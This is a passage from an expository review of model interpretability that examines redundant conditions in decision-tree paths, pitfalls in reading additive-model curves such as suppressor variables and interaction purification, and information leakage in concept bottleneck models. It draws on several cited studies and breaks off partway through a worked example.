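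Several comparisons suggest that the format matters as well as the length, but no format was best in all of them. Lage and colleagues report that in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), people who worked on credit scoring preferred decision tables to the other formats and were more accurate with them. Lage and colleagues also cite a study of games in which users preferred trees to tables, and another study in which people described parts of a model faster and more accurately from decision sets than from rule lists.

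*What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) criticises training methods that assume a small model is a comprehensible one, because they can produce models too simple to be either accurate or comprehensible. Slack and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers asked people to help choose among trees during training. The best guide to which trees people could use was sometimes the number of nodes and sometimes the average path length, depending on the data.

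### Conditions that play no part

Some paths in the loan tree included conditions that made no difference to the decision. Even a path with only two tests can have this fault. For example, a tree with five leaves might use three yes-or-no features, a, b and c, written as 1 or 0. The root tests a, and both branches then test b. If b = 1, the answer is "yes" whatever the values of a and c. If b = 0, the answer is "no" when a = 0 and depends on c when a = 1.

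| Path | Answer | Conditions that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | no | a = 0, b = 0 |
| a = 0, b = 1 | yes | b = 1 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | yes | b = 1 |
| a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 | no | b = 0, c = 0 |
| a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 | yes | a = 1, c = 1 |

The path "a = 1, b = 1" leads to "yes", but b = 1 is enough on its own, whatever the value of a. A reader who is shown this path will probably think that a = 1 counted too, especially because a is at the root, where people tend to look for the most important feature.

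Izza and colleagues find such redundant conditions by comparing a path with every leaf that gives a different answer. The conditions kept from the path must contradict each of those leaves on at least one feature, or a case with the other answer could satisfy them. The path "a = 1, b = 1" contradicts the "no" leaf "a = 0, b = 0" on both features, but it contradicts the other "no" leaf, "a = 1, b = 0, c = 0", only on b. The condition on b is therefore necessary, and because it rules out both leaves, the condition on a is redundant. The path "a = 1, b = 0, c = 1" contradicts the first "no" leaf only on a and the second only on c, so the conditions on a and c are necessary and the condition on b is redundant.

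Four of the five paths contain a redundant condition, and they cover six of the eight possible combinations of a, b and c. A better tree would test b first and predict "yes" if b = 1. Otherwise it would test a, and then c if necessary. This tree makes the same predictions with four leaves, and only two of its paths, covering two of the eight combinations, contain a redundant condition.

Every tree that makes these predictions contains some redundancy. The prediction is "yes" for either of two reasons: b = 1, or both a = 1 and c = 1. When all three features equal 1, both reasons apply, but a tree has to send the case to a single leaf. Some path must therefore include an extra condition to separate the two reasons.

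A path through a decision tree can include many conditions that aren't needed to explain its result. If a clinic refers patients who have any of ten warning signs, a tree can test the signs one at a time and lead to "refer" at the first one present. The longest path to a referral then lists nine absent signs and one present sign, though the present sign is the only reason for the referral. Reordering the tests doesn't shorten this path, so even the smallest possible tree contains it. Izza and colleagues proved this in 2022 for any number of features. They worry that superfluous conditions in a medical tree could keep a physician from focusing on the symptoms that matter.

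### How common redundant conditions are

In their 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues measured how often paths contain redundant features in trees trained on 67 public data sets with two tools. One tool, Interpretable AI, is a recent product designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to six levels. The other, ITI, is older and produced deeper trees on average. An average of 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees contained at least one redundant feature, compared with 46.9% in the ITI trees.

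The share of paths with redundant features varied widely between data sets. In a 22-leaf Interpretable AI tree that rates cars, 86% of the paths had redundant features, while a 61-leaf tree for handwritten digits had none, so even a small tree can have the problem. Paths with redundant features covered an average of 20.1% of all possible inputs for Interpretable AI and 37.7% for ITI, and in the worst cases 89% and 98%. These percentages are calculated as if every combination of feature values were equally likely. Some combinations are more common than others among real applicants or patients, so the share of people who would get a misleading path could be much higher or lower.

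Published examples have the same fault. Izza and colleagues list 24 trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers, some with only two tests, and every tree has at least one path with a redundant test. Their 2020 paper gives a familiar example, a tree for deciding whether the weather suits tennis. It tests humidity first and, on humid days, checks the outlook. The path for a humid, overcast day includes both facts, but an overcast sky is enough for a "yes" whatever the humidity.

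The gap between the number of conditions on a path and the number of features needed to guarantee its prediction is widest in deep trees. In one tree for thyroid disease, a path had 40 conditions, but five or six features were enough. Some of this gap may come from ITI often testing the same feature several times on a path. A reader can merge "under 60" and "under 40" without a program. But in the tree for road accidents, nine features were enough for a path of 48 conditions, and few readers would find those nine unaided.

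A program can remove the redundant conditions almost instantly. Izza and colleagues needed an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI and 0.29 for ITI. The shortened explanation is still exactly true of the tree, but there may be several. In another tree, one path with ten conditions had 39 different shortened explanations, each with two to four features. None contains a superfluous feature, so the program or its user has to choose among them on other grounds.

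Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. Their proofs and measurements concern explanation length, and they did not test any readers. Someone can easily follow a path of three conditions even if one of them is redundant. That person would succeed in the experiments by Slack and colleagues, because following the path leads to the right prediction. But they may misunderstand the reason for the prediction, which matters most when the path is used to justify the prediction to somebody else.

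### Smaller trees and rule lists

Rudin answers complaints about large trees by pointing to newer training methods that search for small ones. Izza and colleagues collected several trees that the developers of such methods had published. In the table below, CART is an older method that chooses one test at a time, while BinOCT, OSDT and its successor GOSDT search for an optimal tree.

| Data | Method | Leaves | Accuracy | Paths with redundant features |
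|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | OSDT | 5 | 67% | 60% |
| Monk 1 (artificial puzzle) | BinOCT | 7 | 91% | 28% |
| Monk 1 (artificial puzzle) | OSDT | 7 | 100% | 57% |
| Monk 2 (artificial puzzle) | CART | 16 | 69% | 62% |
| Monk 2 (artificial puzzle) | GOSDT | 9 | 73% | 55% |
| Tic-tac-toe | BinOCT | 8 | 77% | 75% |
| Tic-tac-toe | OSDT | 8 | 83% | 75% |

These results support Rudin's claim about size. On the second Monk puzzle, GOSDT's tree was more accurate than CART's and had nine leaves instead of 16. But searching for a small tree did not remove the redundancy. On the first puzzle, the more accurate tree had twice as many redundant paths as the less accurate tree of the same size.

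The five-leaf tree for COMPAS data predicts whether someone will be arrested again. One of its paths predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes. The age and the number of priors are enough to determine that prediction, so the clean juvenile record makes no difference. But a defendant who reads the whole path might reasonably wonder why that record counts against him.

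How much accuracy a small tree loses depends on the data. Arrests are hard for any model to predict, so a tree with only a few leaves may lose little, as the CORELS rule list showed. Tic-tac-toe data has no noise, because the finished board determines whether the player with the crosses has won, but a tree with eight leaves still gets 17% of the boards wrong.

That tree can be summarised in one sentence, as predicting a win if there is a cross in the centre or in two corners on the same side. Hardly anyone would see this from a single path. The longest path to a "win" has five conditions but needs only two of them, the crosses in the two right-hand corners. Even this shortened explanation is true only of the model, since two corners don't win a game without the square between them. Eight short rules, one for each line of three squares, would classify every board correctly. Izza and colleagues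 noted in 2020 that decision lists and decision sets can state some relationships briefly where a tree cannot.

Only some rule lists avoid the problem with redundant conditions. In the CORELS list, as in Rudin's loan model, all the rules lead to the same prediction, so meeting any one of them is enough for that prediction, while the opposite prediction requires meeting none. If the rules led to different predictions, a reader who saw only the third rule would not know that it applies only to people who failed to meet the first two.

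*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) describes a quiz in which compact rules saved time. Seventy undergraduates who had spent a few weeks in a machine-learning class read models for credit-card data and used each to make two predictions. They took less than half as long with rules from the paper's own method, which favours few rules and allows several values in one condition, as with rules from two older methods. They were least accurate with SBRL, a method that produces ordered rule lists. The order may have confused them, but two predictions per model are too few to tell.

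Small trees are much less accurate on some tasks than on others. Interpretable AI reports 100% accuracy for a tree with 20 leaves on data about mushrooms, but only 58% on data about letters of the alphabet for a tree with 64 leaves, the most that six levels allow. Higher accuracy on the letters would require a larger tree, better features or another kind of model.

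## Do the curves of an additive model show what the model does?

An additive model has no branches. It has one curve for each feature, which assigns points to every value that the feature can take, and its prediction depends on the total:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

E[y] is the model's predicted average outcome for a case with these features, b is a constant, and f₁ to f_d are the curves. The link function g puts the outcome on a scale where points can be added. If g leaves the outcome as it is and every curve is a straight line, f_i(x_i) = w_i x_i, the model is a linear regression. For yes-or-no outcomes, g is usually the logarithm of the odds, and straight lines then give a logistic regression. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) trace additive models back to 1986 in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. The early ones used smooth curves, while newer ones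 build each curve from many small decision trees or from a neural network that takes a single feature.

### Reading one curve and adding up many

Suppose a hospital's model of the risk of death has b = −3. For a patient aged 80 with low blood pressure, a doctor reads +1.2 from the age curve and +0.8 from the pressure curve. Adding these to b gives a total of −1, or a risk of 27%. The doctor can't read a change in probability from the height of a curve alone, because the effect of each point depends on the total. One extra point raises the risk from 5% to 12% if the total was −3, but from 50% to 73% if it was 0.

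In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) say that people can easily simulate a generalized additive model (GAM) by reading its graphs and adding the values. This is plausible for a model with few features, but the ten data sets in their comparison have between 6 and 57. With 57 features, a single prediction requires reading 57 graphs, adding the values and converting the total from log-odds to a probability. Slack and colleagues found that over a third of their participants failed to work out the prediction of a small logistic regression, even with a worksheet.

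The curves are much better suited to questions about one feature. The doctor can see from the pressure curve alone how many points a rise in blood pressure from 170 to 180 would add, because the answer is the same for every patient. In a decision tree, the answer could depend on all the other features. So an additive model can be decomposable, in Lipton's sense, even when it is much too large to simulate.

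Pairwise terms weaken this advantage. Builders add terms of the form f_ij(x_i, x_j) when two features have a joint effect that separate curves cannot express, and they usually display each term as a coloured map. Because 57 features form 1,596 possible pairs, training procedures typically select a limited number. If blood pressure appears in six maps, the doctor has to find the patient's position before and after the change on all six, as well as on the curve. According to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), the simulatability and decomposability of additive models depend on their link functions and interactions.

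### Questions for a computer

A program can do the adding and also answer questions that a reader cannot settle by looking at the curves. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) worked out how hard several such questions are to answer. One is which features form the smallest set that guarantees a prediction, information that redundant conditions in a decision tree obscure.

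Suppose a lender approves applicants with a total of at least 0, and b = −1. An applicant gets 3 points for savings, 1.5 for a job and 1 for credit history, for a total of 4.5. The lowest possible points for these features are −2, −0.5 and 0, so changing them could lower the total by at most 5, 2 and 1 points. If the savings stay the same, the total can't fall below 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, so the applicant is still approved. If the savings can change, the total can fall to −0.5, which is a rejection. The savings are therefore the smallest sufficient reason for the approval. In general, a program ranks the features by how far their points could fall and holds them fixed in that order, starting with the largest possible drop, until the remaining features can't change the decision. This is fast as long as the program can find the lowest and highest values of each curve.

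It can also be hard to tell whether a feature ever changes a decision, even when every feature has only a few possible values. A feature worth at most 0.1 points can do so only if the other features can bring the total to within 0.1 of the threshold. Thirty other yes-or-no features have about a billion combinations, and Bassan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no method can check this quickly for every model. A reader who sees that a curve is not flat may therefore believe that the feature matters when it never changes a decision.

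SHAP scores are easy to compute for an additive model that predicts a number, provided the features are independent and have either few values or smooth curves. Each score is the height of the feature's curve at the feature's value minus the curve's average height. The scores become hard to compute once a threshold turns the total into a yes or no. For features with a fixed list of possible values, rounding the model's weights makes the computation manageable again.

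These results describe worst cases, so they are less discouraging for practice than they sound. Bassan and colleagues show that even the highest point of a single curve can be hard to find if a neural network or a collection of trees produces the curve and the feature can take any value. But many training procedures first divide each feature into a fixed number of intervals, and a program can then check them all. The analysis leaves out pairwise terms and, like the proofs about decision trees, concerns how much work a computer must do, not how well readers understand the model.

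### A weight on an unrelated feature

People often read the curves to learn about the world as well as the model. This can go wrong even with two features and no error at all. Suppose someone wants to know people's body weight, y, but has only two other measurements. One is their weight when dressed, x₁ = y + n, and the other is the weight of their clothes, x₂ = n. The exact model is

y = x₁ − x₂.

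A person who weighs 73 kilos dressed, in 3 kilos of clothes, weighs 70 kilos undressed. A model that calculates body weight this way gives dressed weight, x₁, a coefficient of 1 and the weight of the clothes a coefficient of −1. But if heavy and light people dress alike, the weight of the clothes alone doesn't help predict body weight. A reader who took the −1 as a fact about people would wrongly conclude that those in heavier clothes tend to be lighter.

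Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, argue that additive models are as prone to this misreading as linear ones. They credit Haufe and colleagues (2014) and Wilming and colleagues (2023) with showing that the best possible model must give suppressors a non-zero weight, so better training cannot remove the problem. The problem also arises in real measurements. *Decoding Vigilance with NIRS*, which predicted reaction times from brain recordings, warns that noisy channels can get strong weights because they help to remove noise from the other channels.

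For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the prediction, divided by the variance of the prediction. In the example, the prediction equals y, so x₁ gets Cov(y + n, y) / Var(y) = 1 and x₂ gets Cov(n, y) / Var(y) = 0. Clark and colleagues extend the idea to curves with PatternGAM, which fits a separate model for each feature. They report that, on a benchmark, it identified the informative features better than popular post-hoc methods or the usual reading of the curves.

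Clark and colleagues go too far when they call "intrinsic interpretability" an illusion on these grounds. The weight of −1 faithfully describes what the model does, since the prediction comes out one kilo too low if a clerk records the clothes as one kilo too heavy. A weight of 0 would be false. The −1 is even true of the people if read correctly, because among those who weigh 73 kilos dressed, the ones in heavier clothes have lighter bodies. The corrected figure measures whether the weight of people's clothes is related to their body weight, which is a different matter. The example therefore shows that a faithful weight is easy to misread, much as Lipton warned about flu vaccination, but it doesn't show that additive models are unfaithful.

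### One function, several displays

Pairwise terms cause a different problem, because the same model can have several sets of curves and maps. Suppose a lender gives one point to applicants who have both a job (x₁ = 1) and savings (x₂ = 1), and nothing to anyone else. The score is x₁x₂. The obvious display has two flat curves and a map with a single point in one corner. But the score is also equal to

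−1/4 + x₁/2 + x₂/2 + (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2).

Now each feature has a curve with a slope of 1/2, and the map contains only a remainder.

| Job | Savings | Score | Constant and curves | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| no | yes | 0 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| yes | no | 0 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| yes | yes | 1 | +3/4 | +1/4 |

The two displays describe the same decisions. With the first, someone who looks only at the curves will think that having a job makes no difference. With the second, they will think that a job is worth half a point, which is right on average if half of all applicants have savings. If jobs and savings are also independent, these two curves account for two thirds of the variation in scores.

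*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proposes choosing the display in which an interaction contains only what the separate curves cannot express. Its method moves the average of each row and column of a map into the matching curve, and repeats this until every average is zero, without changing the model's predictions. In the example, the map's row for applicants with a job contains 0 and 1. The method moves the average of 1/2 to the job curve, which leaves −1/2 and +1/2 in the row. After the same step for the columns, the map contains only the remainder in the table. The method also shows that "both" and "either" are less different than they look. A model that gives a point for having either a job or savings has the same curves as one that requires both, and its remainder has the same size but the opposite sign.

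Purification made a visible difference on real data. A map of California house prices by latitude and longitude originally showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this error. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purification changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory test, even though the training procedure was designed to fit the curves before the interactions.

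Even under the rule, a model has no single correct display, because the averages depend on who the applicants are. If 90% of them have savings, independently of whether they have a job, the job curve has a slope of 0.9, but if only 10% do, the slope is 0.1. Two banks could therefore use the same model and publish very different curves. Lengerich and colleagues found that the strength of many effects in models of COMPAS scores varied with the distribution they assumed, and they recommend specifying the distribution before interpreting any effect. Whether there is an interaction at all also depends on the scale. If an outcome is the product of two positive features, its logarithm is log x₁ + log x₂, so a logarithmic link function removes the interaction.

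### Equally accurate models with different curves

Additive models trained on the same data can have different curves even when they predict about equally well. Chang and colleagues trained several kinds on the Broward County records and measured how often each ranked a person who reoffended above one who did not. Three of them scored between 74.2% and 74.5%, a gap much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Yet the curve for race was almost flat in one of the three and showed a strong effect in another. The three models also differed on whether risk rises with the length of a person's stay in jail.

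The Rashomon effect, which Rudin welcomes because it gives experts a choice of models, can mislead an auditor. Chang and colleagues explain that a procedure that favours few features may leave race out and recover the same information from correlated features. The flat curve for race is still faithful, since the model doesn't use race directly. But the auditor may wrongly conclude that there is no racial disparity in the data or in the predictions.

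When features are correlated, a model's accuracy can be a poor guide to which of them affect the outcome. Zhang, Martinelli and John showed this with artificial data in which only three features, x₁, x₅ and x₆, directly affected the outcome. A model using these three had an average error of 0.528. When they replaced x₅ with x₃, from which x₅ had been generated, the error rose only to 0.539. Random noise accounted for about 0.5 of the error in both cases. Someone who had seen only the second model might have told a doctor to act on x₃, even though it had no direct effect on the outcome.

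The training procedure also determines which faults in the data a reader can see. Chang and colleagues give an example from intensive care, using a measure of how well oxygen passes from a patient's lungs into the blood. Staff often didn't measure it in healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The risk curve should therefore drop sharply at 332, and it did in models built from trees. A smooth curve could not follow the drop and became distorted between 300 and 600, where it underestimated the risk. The tree-based models also showed dips in risk near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds.

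But a jagged curve is not always more accurate than a smooth one. When Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still produced a jump at 225. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models overall, but a reader who sees a dip in a curve has to find out whether it comes from the patients, the records or the training procedure.

### What data scientists made of the curves

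Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists notice such things. They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted these problems in 1994 census data and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven employees of a large technology company, each given a printed tutorial, explored the data and a model and answered questions about them. Six used an additive model with its curves, and five used SHAP displays of a black box made of many decision trees.

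| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Data from 1994 may not suit a model for today | 10 |
| The same kind of employer under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded as two features | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

The researchers counted even a sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. The missing ages resemble the oxygen example. The researchers had replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. One participant using the additive model saw the spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the displays at 5.6 out of 7. Some said they trusted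 the tools for being popular and publicly available.

Eleven people are too few to compare the two tools, so Kaur and colleagues followed up with an online survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the additive model and half saw the SHAP displays. Within each group, about half saw displays in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Participants answered four questions that tested whether they could read the displays, and rated their confidence, their mental effort and the model's readiness for use.

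People with the additive model read the displays more accurately, were more confident that they understood them and reported less mental effort. When the displays were manipulated, participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, and those with the additive model were more sceptical than the others. But few mentioned a specific suspicion, and the manipulation did not significantly affect whether they considered the model ready for use. Across all conditions, only 18% rated it unready and 14% were neutral.

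Participants also had to describe what the axes meant. Each display had an axis labelled "Score" or "SHAP value". The results for the two tools combined were poor.

| Display | Accurate | Partly accurate | Repeated the label | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| One feature | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
| All features | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48.0% |

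Many of those who did not understand the score thought it was the model's prediction or the person's actual income group. In an additive model, the score is one feature's contribution to a total, which the link function then converts into a probability. A person can find the highest point of a curve without knowing this, which is probably why participants could answer reading questions and still misdescribe the axis. But they could not have worked out a prediction from the curves or judged whether an effect was large.

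The comparison favours additive models, but it does not isolate the benefit of an inherently interpretable model, because the two groups saw different styles of graph as well as different models, though the models were similar in accuracy. Some of the researchers had also helped develop the software for the additive model, although they were just as frank about its failures as about those of SHAP. More troubling for both approaches, people took the existence of a graph as a reason to trust the model. More experienced participants read the graphs better and were less willing to deploy the model.

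Doctors did better on an easier task in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann et al., 2020), where they judged statements about important properties of risk curves and maps. They were right 83% of the time and typically felt certain that they had understood. Each statement had two possible answers, so if we allow for lucky guesses, the doctors knew about two thirds of them. Their understanding depended on how complex the curves were. The study suggests that doctors can read the graphs, but not that they would recognise a suppressor or notice that someone had filled gaps in the records with an average.

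### Simpler curves and expert editing

Builders can make the curves easier to read by constraining them, but each constraint has a drawback. Using fewer features leaves fewer curves to add up. It can also make predictions worse for small groups, for whom an otherwise unimportant feature may matter. On census data, Chang and colleagues compared an additive model that concentrates on the strongest features with one that uses the features more evenly. The first model's errors, measured by how far its probabilities were from the outcomes, were 5% larger overall but 19% larger for the 271 people whose race the census recorded as "other". On the Broward County data, the difference was under 0.5% overall and over 6% for Asian defendants, but there were only 31 of them, so the second figure could easily be due to chance.

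Smoothness and monotonicity constraints make each curve easier to describe. A monotonic curve can only rise or only fall, so a monotonicity constraint would remove the dips at 175, 200 and 225 from a curve in which risk rises with blood pressure. That may be right for a model used to guide treatment, since a doctor should not infer that a patient with a pressure of 201 needs less care than one with 199. But an auditor looking for odd patterns in the records would want to see the dips. A hospital might reasonably train an unconstrained model to check its data and a constrained one for use on the ward.

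Some ambiguities in the curves can be removed. Adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction the same, so builders usually require each curve to average zero. A similar problem arises when a model chooses among three or more outcomes, because it has a set of curves for each outcome, and adding the same curve to every set changes no prediction. As a result, a curve for pneumonia could rise with age even though the predicted probability of pneumonia falls. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2018) sets out two conditions that keep the curves from misleading readers, and a way to make any trained additive model meet them without losing accuracy.

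No convention of this kind determines which of two correlated features an effect should be attributed to. Researchers have tried penalising models whose curves correlate, but if two features are identical, a penalised model keeps one arbitrarily. Zhang, Martinelli and John prefer to show experts several good models and let them choose. This shows the uncertainty, but an expert who already has 57 curves to read may not want to read five versions of each.

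Experts can also correct a model directly. *GAM Changer* (2021) presents an interactive tool for editing the curves, and Hegselmann and colleagues consider it an advantage of additive models that doctors can review each curve or map and remove it if necessary. A clear candidate for removal is a curve from an earlier pneumonia model, mentioned by Lengerich and colleagues, in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Few doctors would want a hospital to treat asthma as protective. Nobody could make a correction this specific to an ordinary neural network by changing a few of its weights.

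But the editor has to understand more than the curve on the screen. In the model of body weight, a careful expert might delete the curve for clothes because clothes don't affect a person's weight. The model would then predict 73 kilos for the person who weighs 70. Flattening the curve for race is also unreliable, because race may still affect the score through a map, and features that correlate with race keep their own curves. An editor can catch both mistakes by purifying the interactions first and testing the edited model on new cases, including cases from small groups.

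## How does hidden information pass through a concept bottleneck?

Small trees and additive models need features that mean something to their readers. A photograph supplies only pixels, and a curve for the brightness of a single pixel would be uninformative. Concept bottleneck models instead turn the image into named concepts, such as "striped wings" or "bone spur", and predict the answer from those concepts alone, so a reader can check the concepts against the image. But these models can be subject to what researchers call leakage, in which the number representing a concept contains information beyond what the concept's name suggests, and the model uses that information to predict the answer.

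### From image to concepts to answer

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea and applied it to modern neural networks. In these models, a concept predictor g takes the image x and produces one number per concept, ĉ = g(x). An answer predictor f then computes the answer from these numbers, ŷ = f(ĉ). The answer predictor never receives the image, so everything it uses has to pass through the concept numbers, which form the bottleneck. One can build such a model by shrinking one layer of an ordinary network to one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept. People must first label the training images with the true concepts.

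Koh and colleagues tried the design on two tasks. In one, the model graded arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists had assessed, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In the other, it sorted photographs of birds into 200 species using 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as the colour of the wings. There are three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training fits each part separately. The answer predictor learns from the true concepts and only meets predicted ones when the model is in use.
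- Sequential training fits the concept predictor first, then fits the answer predictor to its outputs.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts). A small λ gives priority to the answer.

Models with the bottleneck were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. On the x-rays, the joint and sequential models had a typical error of 0.42 grades, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the joint model misidentified the species 20% of the time, the independent and sequential models about 24%, and the ordinary network 17.5%.

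The main attraction of the design is the concept intervention. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can set that concept to "absent", and the answer predictor recalculates the grade. No radiologist used the model in the study by Koh and colleagues, who simulated interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the values recorded in the data. Replacing two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

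A concept bottleneck model passes on a hard concept as 0 or 1, and a soft concept as a probability in between. Some models pass on the log-odds instead, which can be any number. Soft concepts have the advantage of showing how confident the model is, but they also cause most of the problems with hidden information.

### How one score can carry two facts

Suppose a model must tell apart two equally common species of bird, and its only concept is "stripes". Both species are striped, so the true concept is 1 for every bird, and using it to identify the species would be no better than guessing. But one species has fainter stripes, and the concept predictor gives it a score of 0.75, compared with 0.95 for the bold species. A reader sees "striped" in both cases, while an answer predictor with a threshold of 0.85 classifies every bird correctly.

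Mutual information measures the surplus. I(A; B) is the number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. Two equally likely species give 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning the true concept removes none of it, so I(stripes; species) = 0, while learning the score removes all of it, so I(score; species) = 1.

Whether the model uses this bit depends on how it was trained. In independent training, the answer predictor is given only a 1 for both species, so it cannot learn a threshold at 0.85. In sequential training, it learns to use the difference between the scores, even though the concept predictor learned nothing about species. Joint training can also create such a difference, because doing so reduces the total error.

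A common measure of error shows how strong this incentive is. When the model gives a score of s to something true, the error is −ln(s). Scores of 0.95 and 0.75 for birds that are all striped give an average error of 0.17, while perfect scores would give none. Guessing between the two species gives an error of ln 2, or 0.69, and knowing the species gives almost none. Leakage therefore lowers the total error whenever 0.17λ is less than 0.69, which is true for any λ below about 4. Raising λ may not prevent leakage, because scores of 0.99 and 0.98 also separate the species perfectly if the answer predictor is sensitive enough. Their average error is only 0.015, so they lower the total for any λ below about 46.

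Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards each unit for containing its concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

### Two kinds of leakage

The stripes are an example of task leakage, in which the number for a concept tells more about the answer than the true concept does. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines it as

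I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

where Cᵢ is the true concept, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, and Y the answer. Leakage between concepts means that the representation of one concept tells more about another concept than the true values do:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

If the bold species has a hooked beak and the faint one a straight beak, the stripes score also carries 1 bit about the beak. Adding "hooked beak" to the model's list of concepts would give it a proper way to tell the species apart, but it might keep using the stripes score too. A user who corrected a mistake about the beak would then change only one of the two places where the model keeps that information.

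Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts can leak. A single 0 or 1 that always matches the true concept carries the same information as that concept, so a hard concept can leak only by being wrong. If the concept predictor missed the faint stripes and reported 0 for that species, the hard concept would reveal the species perfectly. But a reader with the photographs could notice, because half of the displayed concepts would be false, whereas in the soft version they are all correct.

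### Concepts that should have been useless

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, reused the knee x-rays and trained models with only one concept at a time. One concept should contain much less information about the grade than ten do. For comparison, they predicted the grade from the true concept. The table gives the typical error in grades, with the range across the ten single concepts.

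| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concepts | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained model did almost as well with any single concept as with all ten, and far better than the true value of that concept would allow. Most of the information it used must therefore have been something other than the concept's true value. Margeloiu and colleagues describe the results of the other two training methods as similar to those from the true concepts, and suggest that only independent training may do what the design promises. Sequential training may also have a smaller problem, since in their figures its error was lower than that of the true concept for nine of the ten concepts and equal for the other. A predicted value such as 1.4 can contain more information than the whole-number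 grade that a radiologist recorded.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training does leak information. They took a standard collection of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a concept predictor on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both were false for every remaining image. A separate network then used the two scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even. True concepts that never vary cannot help with this, so the network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

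Hidden information passes through because a score depends on how far an image lies from the border between "yes" and "no". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, and the score reflects this even when the answer is "no" for all of them. The concept predictor was not rewarded for encoding how the images varied, but its "is a 4" score closely followed the main direction of that variation (a correlation of −0.72). That direction alone was enough to tell odd digits from even 86% of the time.

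This might have worked because 4 is even and 5 is odd, so Mahinpei and colleagues repeated the test with meaningless concepts. They kept only images of 0, 1, 6 and 7, and defined each concept by a random cut through the space of pixel values, counting images on one side as "true". They again trained one network to predict the concepts and another to tell odd from even, and averaged the accuracy over ten runs.

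| Random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network with access to all the pixels reached 99%. With a hundred meaningless soft concepts, the model recovered most of that accuracy. The hard concepts also did much better than guessing, and Mahinpei and colleagues count this as evidence that hard concepts too encode more than intended. But a random cut may put more even digits on one side than the other, and correctly reporting the side then passes on no more than the true concept contains. The hard results show that a set of concepts can predict well without meaning anything. The gap between the columns, which grows from 3 points to 14, is better evidence of leakage.

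*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar contrast on artificial data whose concepts contain no information about the answer. Soft concepts gave high accuracy, while hard concepts reduced it to about 50%, as expected for uninformative concepts.

### When a concept is missing

In practice a concept set is more likely to be incomplete than useless. Mahinpei and colleagues built a case simple enough to calculate. Each example has three hidden numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the answer is "yes" if at least two are positive. The model has concepts for the signs of the first two numbers but not the third. If the first two signs agree, which happens half the time, they determine the answer. If they differ, the answer depends on the third sign, and a guess is right half the time. The best possible accuracy from the two true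 concepts is therefore 75%.

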